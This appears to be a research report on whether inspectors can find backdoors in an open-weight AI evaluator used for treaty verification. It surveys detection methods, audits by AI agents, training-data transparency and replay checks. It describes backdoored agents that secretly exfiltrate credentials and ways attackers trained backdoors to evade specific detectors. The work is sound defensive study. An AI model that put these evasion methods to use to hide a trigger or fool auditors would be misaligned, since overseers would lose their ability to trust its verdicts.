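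If the inspector can only ask questions and read answers, the proof covers any classifier. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model changes its answer only when the input contains a valid signature. An inspector without the key cannot feasibly find even one input on which the clean and backdoored versions differ, and seeing several triggered inputs doesn't help the inspector create a new one. But *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad et al., 2026) points out that the signature check is easy to discover in the weights. This is a strong reason to prefer an open-weight evaluator to a closed model that the states can only question.

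If the inspector has the weights and the training data, the proof covers only two simple designs, a method called random Fourier features and a network with a single hidden layer of random weights. The attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proof does not apply to today's language models because they have many layers and their developers train the weights in all of them.

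Several researchers have tried to extend it:

- *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) applies the idea to models that have gone through a form of cryptographic scrambling. Eggen and colleagues describe this as mainly theoretical, with no demonstration on a practical model.
- Draguns and colleagues built backdoors into language models that an inspector with the weights cannot feasibly trigger. According to Eggen and colleagues, the inspector might still be able to tell that a backdoor is there.
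- *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) offers a proof for trained models, but it compares the backdoored model with a noisy copy of the original, not with the original itself.
- Eggen and colleagues planted backdoors in two common types of image classifier. They conjecture that nobody can detect these efficiently, but they have not proved it.
- Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites a proof by Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa that covers some deep networks and holds even against an inspector with unlimited computing power.

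None of these results proves that someone could hide an undetectable backdoor in an ordinary language model with public weights, or that inspectors could find a backdoor if there were one.

A backdoor is harder to hide if the attacker can only poison the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a backdoor that the model learns entirely from labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs. Such a backdoor works only if ordinary training can teach the model the rule for recognising triggers. In that case, an inspector with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. In Kaneko's tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked and kept its rule hidden.

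The inspector needs examples of triggered inputs for this, and treaty inspectors would usually have none at the start. Kaneko's result also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the randomness of training. A developer or someone who alters the released file can do both, so they remain the most worrying sources of a backdoor that inspectors cannot find.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

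Goldwasser and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model's owner could sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, and compared this to people washing their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them.

Their example is a program that adds numbers but is wrong for a random 15% of questions. To add *x* and *y* safely, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks it to add the two results, which cancels out *u*. The program never receives the original question, so an attacker who has corrupted the answer to that question gains nothing. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so the user repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the most common total.

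The researchers proved that versions of this method work when the correct answers approximately follow certain mathematical patterns, such as linear functions, polynomials and short decision trees. Nobody knows a similar way to break up the question "did the developer run every test on the released version?" The states could have ordinary code replace names and dates before the evaluator reads the records. This would remove some triggers, but one in the wording or subject matter might survive.

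Training the evaluator further on clean data may not remove a backdoor. Khilar tried one round of this on 17 backdoored models, and the trigger still worked 99% of the time on average. These models had far fewer parameters than an evaluator would, but the result agrees with what Hubinger and colleagues found about safety training.

### Bias that nobody intended

An evaluator's training could also lead it to treat two countries' models differently without anyone intending it. According to *Residual-as-Teacher*, a student model can inherit its teacher's persistent errors even when it has plenty of training data. If the evaluator and the model under test had the same teacher, they might make the same chemistry error, and the evaluator would mark that model's wrong answer as right. The evaluator might also give higher marks to answers in a style like its own.

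Favouritism toward a related model can have opposite effects in different parts of an inspection. On a test of dangerous knowledge, generous marking makes the related model look more dangerous and could lead to a false accusation. When the evaluator reads a developer's records, the same bias could make it overlook a violation. The states would therefore have to measure the bias separately for each task. They could also look for an evaluator unrelated to either side's models, but one may be hard to find when developers train on one another's outputs.

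Unintended bias is easier to find than a backdoor because it should appear in ordinary tests. Suppose the states plant 1,000 violations in mock records from each country, and the evaluator misses 10% of one country's and 15% of the other's. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tests, so the states could be fairly confident that the bias was real. They could then adjust for it or choose another model. A backdoor that caused the same bias would not show up unless the mock records happened to contain its trigger.

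## Can an audit of the weights find hidden behaviour?

Researchers can often find backdoors that other researchers have planted, and in one 2026 test they found all of them. They do much worse when the person planting the backdoor knows how they will search for it. Most methods also need something that the auditors of a treaty's evaluator may not have, such as a clean copy of the model or examples of the hidden behaviour. An audit can still lower a state's suspicion of a public model, but how much depends on the detection rate for such models, which the published experiments don't establish.

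### Searching for the trigger

The most direct method is to run the model on many inputs and watch for bad behaviour. The auditor needs only the weights and a way to recognise bad behaviour, but there are too many inputs to try them all. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token sequences, which would take about 200,000 years to test at a million per second. Cleverer searches have not always helped. Khilar reports that in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest to recover triggers that the organisers had hidden in language models, one common search method found about 16% of the triggers in a model called Pythia, roughly as many as trying random sentences.

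Trigger in the Haystack, a scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2026, narrows the search by relying on models' memorisation of some of their training examples. It has the suspect model generate text without a real prompt, which may reproduce some of the poisoned examples. It then collects strings that recur in this text and tests each as a possible trigger by checking how it changes the model's output and its attention (how much the model draws on each earlier token). The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance.

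According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of the six models whose hidden behaviour was writing insecure code. Khilar cites a result, apparently for the same scanner, in which it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms.

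Two outside tests of the scanner's first step were less encouraging. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter wrote 512 texts freely. Only one had any connection to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, took 2,000 samples from each of six backdoored models and ranked tokens by how much more often they appeared than in a clean model's text. The trigger never ranked higher than 2,950th out of 72,558 tokens. Neither test used the complete scanner, so they don't contradict Microsoft's results, but they suggest that some backdoors leave very little for the scanner to find.

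The auditor may not have to guess the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) studied models in which words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers, and the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. A careful developer could remove this advantage by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

Pallakonda and colleagues, who built the agents that secretly upload credentials from 2026 onwards, also tested ways to catch them. One was to raise the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At a temperature of 2, far above normal use, the six backdoored agents uploaded credentials on 2 to 4% of ordinary requests without the trigger, compared with at most 0.6% with the randomness off. Agents trained on the same conversations without the poisoned examples never uploaded credentials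 in 12,000 trials.

This test needs only the weights, but the researchers recognised the upload because they already knew its exact address. A treaty evaluator's hidden behaviour might be to answer "true" when the right answer is "false", and a planted "true" looks exactly like an ordinary mistake. The auditor could count errors on mock records with known answers, but a high temperature would make even a model with no hidden behaviour err more often.

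Standard safety benchmarks did not reveal the backdoors. On a truthfulness test, the larger backdoored agent scored within 0.3 points of its clean counterpart, and on another safety test the backdoored agents scored higher than the clean ones. Benchmarks average over ordinary questions, which don't activate the backdoor.

Tanveer built a scanner that combines several of these ideas. It inserts rare and special tokens into chat prompts and checks whether the model responds with a suspicious action, such as a request to start a program or download a file. Tanveer tried it on 22 files, 5 of which had backdoors. It labelled four of the five "backdoored", and labelled the fifth and all 17 clean files "suspicious". A state whose candidate was labelled "suspicious" would therefore have learned only that the scanner had not found a dangerous action. Tanveer refined the scanner's rules on these files,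 so the scanner would probably do worse on new ones.

### Statistical signs in the weights

An auditor can also look for a backdoor in the weights without running the model. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) does this for LoRA adapters, small add-on files that change a model's behaviour without changing its main weights.

Each adapter changes several large tables of numbers in the model. An auditor can break each change down into a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern has a strength called a singular value, written σ₁ for the strongest pattern, σ₂ for the next, and so on. Ordinary training tends to spread the change over many patterns. Training in a backdoor teaches the model one simple rule, so it tends to concentrate the change in a few patterns. The strongest pattern's share of the total strength, σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …),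 is one measure of this concentration.

The researchers computed five statistics of this kind for each of four tables, which gave 20 numbers per adapter. For each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, they used 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters to fit a formula that separates the two. They then tested it on 50 new clean and 50 new backdoored adapters per model, and it classified all 300 correctly.

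Even a perfect score on 50 backdoored files leaves some doubt, because a detector that misses 6% of backdoors would still catch all 50 about one time in 20 (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045). The test conditions are a bigger limitation. The test files had the same two triggers as the files used to fit the formula, and the researchers assumed that the attacker did not try to evade the detector.

The auditors of a treaty's evaluator would have to check a complete model instead of a small add-on, without a hundred backdoored versions of it to learn from. They could make some by planting backdoors in their own copies, but the formula would then be fitted to the kinds of backdoor they had thought of.

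The method may also work less well on large models. Khilar cites another detector of this type that scored a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters but 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Khilar also reports that TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting backdoors, concluded that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

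### Comparing the file with a clean version

If the auditor has a copy of the model from before anyone could have planted a backdoor, subtracting the old weights from the new ones shows exactly what changed. But ordinary further training also changes most of the weights, so the auditor has to work out which part of the difference belongs to a backdoor.

Khilar's method looks for the trigger in this difference. If training taught the model to react to a particular token, the parts of the model that read this token should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. For each token *k*, the method takes the vector *x(k)* that represents the token inside the model and multiplies it by the change in the weights, Δ*W*. The size of the result is the token's score:

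σ(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* · *x(k)*‖

These scores are nearly useless on their own, because any further training of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore also trained a handful of clean versions and measured how far each token's score lay above what is normal for that token:

*z(k)* = (σ(*k*) − average for clean versions) / standard deviation for clean versions

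In one model, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:". Without running the suspect model, the method gave "ledger" the highest *z* of all 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary. Across 14 models from two families, the top candidate was part of the trigger every time. The method can also simply detect whether a model has a backdoor. In one test, it initially raised false alarms on two of six clean models, which had been trained more gently than the others, but it raised none after Khilar corrected for the difference. All of the models had less than half a billion parameters, far fewer than any plausible evaluator would have.

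Petrowitsch and colleagues used a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, and looked for the hidden behaviour instead of the trigger. They planted five backdoors, such as one that makes the model bring up whales when a code appears and one that makes it criticise Elon Musk whenever a prompt is about him. They trained one of the five in two ways, which gave six backdoored models, and then made a second version of each to evade some of the detectors, for a total of 12 test cases. Each detector compared the backdoored model with the clean original and produced a ranked list of words. The best detector identified words that the changes in the weights made more likely, and in 11 of the 12 cases its top ten included a word that pointed to the hidden behaviour, such as "whale".

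The researchers knew which word to look for, but an auditor would have to notice it in a list that also includes words like "the", "for" and "who". The team also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. In one of the 11 successful cases, the control produced the telltale words just as strongly, so the detector had found the effect of the training rather than the backdoor. The one case outside the top ten was the standard version of the Musk backdoor, where the first telltale word came 20th. Of the five, this backdoor is the closest to what a state would fear, because the model's judgement shifts only when a particular party comes up.

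Another of their methods searched for the trigger and ranked it first or second in four of six models. It also ranked the trigger high in the control models, which had been trained on the phrase but had no backdoor. An auditor would therefore have to test each candidate phrase to see whether it changes the model's behaviour.

Pallakonda and colleagues tested a simpler comparison that measures only how far the weights have moved from the original. The backdoored agents' weights had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as those of clean agents with the same training. To use this comparison, the auditor has to train a clean agent with the suspect agent's recipe, which a dishonest publisher could misstate.

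How much these methods would help depends on who planted the backdoor. If someone altered the file after release, it can be compared with the developer's original, and even tiny changes stand out. In the Phi-2 model that Tanveer altered, the largest change to a row of weights was 226 standard deviations above the average. Comparison would also work well if the two states trained the evaluator further for inspections, because both would have the earlier version and the training recipe. It does little against a developer who planted the backdoor during the original training, because there is no earlier version known to be clean. The developer may have published the raw model from before its assistant training, but that model could contain the backdoor too.

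### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe is a simple formula that classifies a model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes from an input), for instance as "about to misbehave" or "behaving normally". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes scored above 0.99, where 1 is perfect, at detecting when backdoored test models were about to misbehave. The probes worked even when researchers built them from general pairs of contrasting examples that contained no trigger.

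A probe reacts only when the trigger is in the input, so it would be more useful during an inspection than in an audit beforehand. The two states could run a probe beside the evaluator in the sealed machine and void the verdict if the probe raises an alarm. The alarm would count towards the limit on how much information may leave the machine. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that the states would also need a rough idea of the hidden behaviour. A probe for "I am doing something harmful", for example, may not react to a model that passes a bad record.

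Other tools split the activations into thousands of features and check which respond to the trigger. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), these features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But the researchers already had the triggered prompts to compare, and a treaty's auditors would not have them. Many of the features that detected the trigger didn't control the behaviour, so switching them off rarely stopped it.

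An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to look for unusual activity, and there may not be any. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters that had backdoors making them switch to another language. The triggers worked through some of the same components that the models normally use for that language. A trigger for leniency could similarly work through the components that an evaluator uses when a record really is satisfactory.

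A monitor can instead watch what the evaluator does with its tools. In the system that Pallakonda and colleagues tested, a small classifier checks each command before it runs and passes the most worrying ones to a language model, which decides whether the user's request justifies them. On about 10,000 commands, the system caught every secret upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate commands. All of the uploads were identical, so the test did not measure how well the system would catch different ones. The system needs no access to the weights, and it could stop an evaluator from copying files but not from giving a false verdict.

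### Asking an AI agent to examine the file

The newest approach is to give the file to a strong AI model and ask whether anyone has tampered with it. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, tested this with two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They used 114 files with a small planted edit, made from three open-weight models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, and 103 clean public files. For each file, the agent had a fresh session of up to two hours to inspect the weights and run the model. It had no clean copy for comparison and no hint about the trigger, the hidden behaviour or the place to look.

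| Auditor and type of file | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, edited files | 72.8% | 0.0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, clean files | 1.0% | 0.0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, edited files | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, clean files | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

GPT-6 Astra either reported evidence of an edit or gave no decision. Its reports of edits were nearly always right, but a state could not use it to certify a model because it never declared a file clean. Claude Opus 5.5 did declare some files clean, and 47 of those had backdoors.

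This method requires the least of the auditor, who needs to have only the weights, a capable agent and the hardware to run the suspect model. It is also the only one here with published detection and false-alarm rates on more than a hundred files of each kind, including fairly large models. But all the edited files were made by applying variants of one type of edit to three models. A developer who spread a backdoor throughout the original training might leave nothing comparable for an agent to notice. Zeng and colleagues also ran each agent only once per file, so their results don't show whether a second session would catch what the first missed.

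### When the planter knows the detector

A state that wanted to plant a backdoor in a future treaty evaluator would read the same papers as the auditors, and could design the backdoor to evade their methods. Khilar tested this by adding the detector's score to the training as a penalty, so that the model learned the backdoor while keeping the score for its trigger low. The detector had found the trigger in both models used for this test, but it found neither after training with the penalty, and the backdoor still worked every time. Another attack kept the backdoor out of the layers that the detector examines and filled those layers with random noise. The detector failed on all eight models attacked this way, again without making the backdoor less effective.

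Some of Khilar's evidence remained in all the models trained with the penalty. The trigger still ranked first at some individual point in the network. The method missed it because it combines all the points into one answer. An auditor could read each point separately, but would then have more false candidates to check.

Petrowitsch and colleagues found that different evasions defeat different methods. They trained one version of the whale backdoor to avoid whale words in ordinary text. A method that compares the two models' outputs had ranked "whale" first for the original backdoor, but for this version its highest-ranked whale word was 8,582nd. The best weight comparison still ranked a whale word first. They then reordered and rescaled the internal units of the original backdoored model, which changes the stored weights but not the model's behaviour. The output comparison still ranked a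 whale word first, but the weight comparison's highest-ranked whale word fell to 101st. Auditors should therefore use both methods, although an attacker could also combine the two evasions, which the researchers did not test.

The experiments may also overstate what auditors could find in a real evaluator, because the backdoors were a large part of what the models learned. Poisoned examples made up 20 to 50% of the further training data for the five backdoors that Petrowitsch and colleagues planted, and 12.5% in Khilar's experiments. A developer could mix a backdoor into far more legitimate training data, and its traces might be lost among the other changes. Many of the planted behaviours also had an obvious sign, such as the word "whale" or a command to upload a file, whereas leniency towards one country's records has none.

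Contests test audits more realistically than ordinary experiments do, because the side hiding the behaviour is trying to win. The searchers did badly in the Trojan Detection Challenge and in the contest over models that underperform on purpose. Two states could hold a similar contest on the model they plan to use. One team of experts would plant backdoors in some copies, and another team would look for them without knowing which copies were altered. This would give a detection rate for that model at its actual size, but only for backdoors that a state's own experts can devise. A rival may devise better ones.

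### What a clean audit does to a party's suspicion

Suppose a state thinks there is a 10% chance that a candidate evaluator has a backdoor. The state's audit detects 73% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models, which are roughly GPT-6 Astra's rates in the test by Zeng and colleagues. Out of 1,000 such candidates, 100 would have a backdoor. The audit would flag 73 of those and 9 of the 900 clean models, leaving 27 backdoored and 891 clean models unflagged.

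If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a backdoor is therefore 27 out of 918, or about 3%. If it raises an alarm, the chance is 73 out of 82, or 89%. In general, for a starting suspicion *p*, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the suspicion that remains after an audit finds nothing is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The detection rate matters most in this formula, and it is also the one the state knows least about. The 73% rate comes from edits that researchers made for a test. The rate might be 20% or even 5% against a backdoor that a rival's experts designed to evade known methods.

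| Detection rate | Suspicion left, starting from 10% | Suspicion left, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 9% |
| 73% | 3% | 21% |
| 20% | 8% | 45% |
| 5% | 10% | 49% |

If an audit with a 20% detection rate finds nothing, that should barely lower a state's estimate of the chance that a model has a backdoor. The state's estimate before the audit also makes a large difference. A state that thinks a rival's model is as likely as not to have a backdoor would still put the chance at about one in five after a good audit found nothing, which is probably too high for a treaty about weapons of mass destruction. The same state might accept a model from a country it trusted more.

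A second audit would help if it were likely to catch what the first one missed. If it also detected 73% of the remaining backdoors and found none, the state's suspicion would fall from 3% to 0.8%. But two runs of the same method tend to miss the same backdoors, so the state would gain more from a different method, such as comparing weights if the first audit was an examination by an agent.

### Auditing in secret

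When the weights are public, a state can build its own backdoor detectors and keep them secret, so a developer cannot train a backdoor specifically to evade them. The state can also examine the weights with its best private AI model, which may be stronger than any on the market. If auditors were testing a rival's closed model instead, its owner could see which tests they ran.

Auditors can also re-examine the same weights as their methods improve, so a developer who plants a backdoor today has to evade the detectors of the next several years as well as current ones. A state might find the backdoor only after the evaluator has been in use for some time, but it could then review the verdicts the evaluator had already given.

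A state that finds a backdoor could keep it secret and use it, for example by putting the trigger in its own developers' records so that the evaluator approves them. If a state instead announces that it has found one but won't reveal the trigger or its method, its rival may suspect that it just wants a different evaluator. The states could agree to count such a claim only if the state making it demonstrates the trigger on the public file. Either side can repeat the demonstration in minutes, even if finding the trigger took months.

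The advantage is also uneven. The United States and China have strong private models and could run thousands of two-hour examinations. A smaller member of a multilateral treaty would have to rent an auditor from a company in another country and trust that company.

A state also can't assume that someone has already examined a model just because its weights are public. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, an American research organisation, reviewed how 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 had been evaluated. Only one family met all four of the paper's criteria (PE1 to PE4), and most met none. Even that family could have a backdoor. States that want a public evaluator will therefore have to pay for most of the examination themselves. They could start by agreeing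 on two or three candidates, so that their experts don't spread the work over all 37.

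## Would publishing the training data settle what the weights cannot?

Publishing the training data would make hidden behaviour harder to plant and easier to find, but it would not prove that a model has none. An auditor can't work back from the weights to the documents that shaped them, but a fully open model comes with those documents and most of the other records of its training. Few developers publish this much, and most fully open models are weaker than the best open-weight ones.

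### What the records let an auditor do

An auditor who has the training data can search it for documents that could have planted a backdoor. If the code and settings are also available, someone else can repeat the training. Logs record measurements such as the model's error at each step, and a sudden jump may point to tampering. Developers also save checkpoints, copies of the weights from different stages of training. According to *OLMo* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, published more than 500 checkpoints of its first Olmo model, one every 1,000 steps, and tools that show which data the model was trained on at each step.

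Checkpoints give auditors earlier versions of the model to compare, which weight audits otherwise lack. Suppose an auditor suspects that a certain phrase is a trigger. If the phrase has no effect on the middle checkpoint, the model learned the behaviour in the second half of training. With 500 checkpoints, about nine such tests narrow the change to the interval between two consecutive checkpoints. If the order of the data is public too, the auditor can search only the documents from that interval, about 6 million out of 3 billion. This method doesn't work if the auditor has no phrase to test, and it works less well if the model learned the behaviour gradually.

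### Three fully open families

Ai2's flagship, Olmo 3.1 Think, has 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first training stage of about 5.5 trillion tokens, followed by shorter stages for skills such as mathematics, code and reasoning. Ai2 published the data, code and checkpoints for every stage. In October 2026, Ai2 released software for training larger models, but its Olmicro language models, released on 30 November, have at most 2.7 billion parameters and are meant for research on how models learn.

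*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the supercomputing centre CSCS. The team trained them on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages and published the weights, checkpoints and code, as well as scripts that rebuild the training data. An auditor can rebuild the data this way only if the original public collections are still available and unchanged.

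The strongest fully open model family of 2026 is probably K2 Horizon, from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) in Abu Dhabi. It has six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) reports that four of the models share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, and that the release includes the data, code, logs and checkpoints from every stage.

That release took longer than the first announcement suggested. Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* reported on 3 September that the release included the training data and checkpoints. A day later, *K2 Horizon* (Cornelißen, 2026) found that the linked datasets were not accessible and that IFM had promised but not yet released the largest model's data, training code and checkpoints. Before choosing such a model, states should download everything and check that it is complete.

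### The price in capability

Ettinger and colleagues compared Olmo and Apertus with Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Test (score out of 100) | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Apertus 70B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 78.1 | 0.1 | 70.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.5 | 27.9 | 67.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.4 | 70.2 | 88.8 |
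| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 83.3 | 9.7 | 90.2 |
| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 80.1 | 9.0 | 88.3 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 68.1 | 26.0 | 37.3 |

Olmo was trained on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen. It beat Qwen in mathematics and in following instructions but was clearly behind in science, programming and logic. Apertus did much worse, partly because its developers did not train it to reason at length before answering.

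The table understates the capability lost by requiring full openness, because the strongest open-weight models are many times larger than Qwen 3 32B. K2 Horizon may have reduced that loss. According to IFM's model card, *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, the largest K2 Horizon model matches or beats open-weight models up to 2.6 times its size on long tasks with tools. But when Cornelißen checked, all the published scores came from IFM. A state would have to test the model independently before using it as an evaluator, particularly on elicitation.

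### Searching for a few hundred documents

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report in *OLMoTrace* that the training data for Olmo 2 32B, Olmo 3's predecessor, contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. If a small AI model could screen text for an assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens, screening the whole collection would cost about $460,000. Screening K2 Horizon's 22 trillion tokens would cost $2.2 million, and two governments could easily afford either amount.

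False alarms would be a bigger problem than the price. If an attacker needs only 250 poisoned documents, as in the gibberish experiment, about one document in 12.7 million would be poisoned. A screening model that wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents would produce 3.2 million false alarms. Checking them at a minute each would take one person about 30 years of full-time work.

However, the auditors need to find only one of the 250 documents to raise the alarm. A random sample of 38 million documents has a 95% chance of including at least one. Screening it would cost about $5,500 and produce 38,000 false alarms, which one person could check in about four months. These figures assume that the screening model can detect poisoned documents. A trigger followed by gibberish is easy to detect, but a document that trains a model to be lenient might be a well-written inspection report with a slightly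 generous conclusion.

The auditors should probably start with the last stage of training, which turns the raw model into an assistant. For Olmo 2 32B, this stage used only 1.7 million documents and 1.6 billion tokens. Screening them all would cost $160, or $16,000 with a model that costs a hundred times as much. A developer could plant complicated behaviour efficiently at this stage. The 750 examples it took to train the credential-stealing agents would make up about one document in 2,300.

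States could also measure how well their screening works before they rely on it. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that Apertus's additional training data includes artificial text for research on data poisoning, so auditors could check whether their screening finds it. They could then add subtler examples of their own.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

Liu and colleagues built OLMoTrace to find passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. It uses an index that sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that starts there, so it can look up a passage without reading the whole collection. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches and shows up to ten documents for each. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average.

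A verdict of "true" or "false" is too short to trace, because those words appear in very many documents. The auditors would instead have to trace the evaluator's written reasoning on mock records, before the real inspection. The index would be more useful for checking suspected triggers. If an audit of the weights turned up "Quartz ledger:" as a possible trigger, as in the earlier experiment, auditors could immediately find every document that contained the phrase and read what followed it.

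An attacker can evade exact matching by varying the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming the variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked. The Apertus team also trained its models to strongly suppress word-for-word recall, which protects authors but would leave a tracing tool with fewer matches.

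Even an exact match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, as Liu and colleagues warn. Existing methods for estimating a document's influence on a model need too much computing power for trillions of tokens. An auditor could instead repeat the relevant part of the training without the suspicious documents and see whether the behaviour disappears.

### Repeating part of the training

A dishonest developer could publish a clean set of documents and train on a different one. An auditor can check that the published data produced the weights by repeating the training. The main training of Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that this cost $2.75 million, at $2 per chip-hour. The 3.1 version was trained further after that.

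A cheaper method is to repeat only some segments, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes. The auditor loads one published checkpoint, trains it on the data listed for the next segment, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Repeating 5% of the main training would cost about $140,000. But if the developer cheated in only one segment, a random 5% sample would have a 5% chance of including it.

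The results won't match exactly even if the developer was honest, because the rounding differences that complicate replay can also grow from one training step to the next. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, therefore compare distances. If *W*₀ is the starting checkpoint, *W*₁ the published next checkpoint and *Ŵ*₁ the auditor's result, the error is

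‖*Ŵ*₁ − *W*₁‖ / ½(‖*Ŵ*₁ − *W*₀‖ + ‖*W*₁ − *W*₀‖)

The error is the distance between the two results divided by the average distance the weights moved during the segment. If both runs moved the weights by 100 units and ended 2 units apart, the error is 2%. The auditor accepts the segment if the error is no larger than honest reruns usually produce.

A small change to the weights, such as the edit that planted the backdoor in Phi-2, can pass this test. Exact replay would remove the tolerance, but only if the developer had prepared for it from the start of training.

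Choi and colleagues also devised a test that avoids retraining. A model tends to predict text especially well just after training on it, so an auditor can check whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the data that the developer claims to have just used. The test adds as little as 1.3% to the original training cost, or about $36,000 for Olmo's $2.75 million run. In experiments on GPT-2, it detected invented checkpoints and missing data. It can't detect secret additions, because the auditor doesn't have the extra documents to test.

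Rerunning a segment of training can reveal added data if there is enough of it. In one GPT-2 experiment, researchers added 5% extra data, or about 25 million tokens, to a single segment and detected it this way. That is about 60 times as much text as the 250 poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. Baker and colleagues also list data and code designed to fool partial reruns as an unsolved problem.

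The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own answers and the training text does not exist in advance. This is the last stage of Olmo 3 Think's training and does much to shape how the evaluator reasons, but the auditors would be least able to check it.

### Training a new copy

For a model of Olmo's size, the states could avoid some of these problems by training the evaluator themselves from the published data. They could remove any documents that either side distrusts, then choose the random numbers used in training together and watch the computers during the run. A backdoor the developer had edited into its own weights would not carry over to the new model.

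Any remaining backdoor would have to come from the data, the code or tampering during the new run. Kaneko's result on poisoned data is more useful here than in an ordinary audit, because the labelled examples that an inspector needs would be somewhere in the published collection, though the inspector would still have to find them. A full run would also take about two months. It would produce a model no better than Olmo, so this approach becomes more attractive as fully open models catch up.

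### When the documents look innocent

Even if the auditors read every document and repeated every training step, some hidden behaviour could go undetected. For example, a reader would find nothing suspicious in the number lists from the subliminal learning experiments, and a perfect rerun would produce the same model, including its hidden preference.

Fully open models also learn from other models' outputs. Ben Recht's essay *Open and Shut* points out that Ai2 used Qwen to generate some of Olmo's mathematics data and took some reasoning examples from GPT-4. Auditors can read this text, but they can't examine the data that Alibaba and OpenAI used to train Qwen and GPT-4. K2 Horizon's developers generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic training text. Xing reports that they also published the pipelines that produced it, so auditors can at least see how the text was made. A state that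 distrusted one of the source models could replace that model's text and retrain, though retraining on trillions of tokens would be expensive.

### Legal limits on publication

A developer that wants to publish its training data may not have the right to. Recht describes the law on training data as unsettled. By his account, fair use covers a developer that buys a paper book and scans it for training, but training on the same text bought as an e-book breaks the licence. Even where a developer can legally train on a book, it may not be allowed to post the full text for auditors to download. Publishing the data would also give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue.

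The Apertus team dealt with this by using only openly available data. It excluded websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, even from copies made before they opted out, and filtered out personal information. A developer that has already trained a stronger model on restricted text would have to retrain it to do the same.

Such a developer could show inspectors part of the data in private. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes a hash tree, which combines the hashes of all the training batches into a single hash. The developer gives the inspectors this hash and reveals only the batches they choose to check. The inspectors can confirm that these batches belong to the original set, and can also repeat the training steps that used them. As with partial reruns, though, a small sample would probably miss poisoned documents if they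 were all in one batch.

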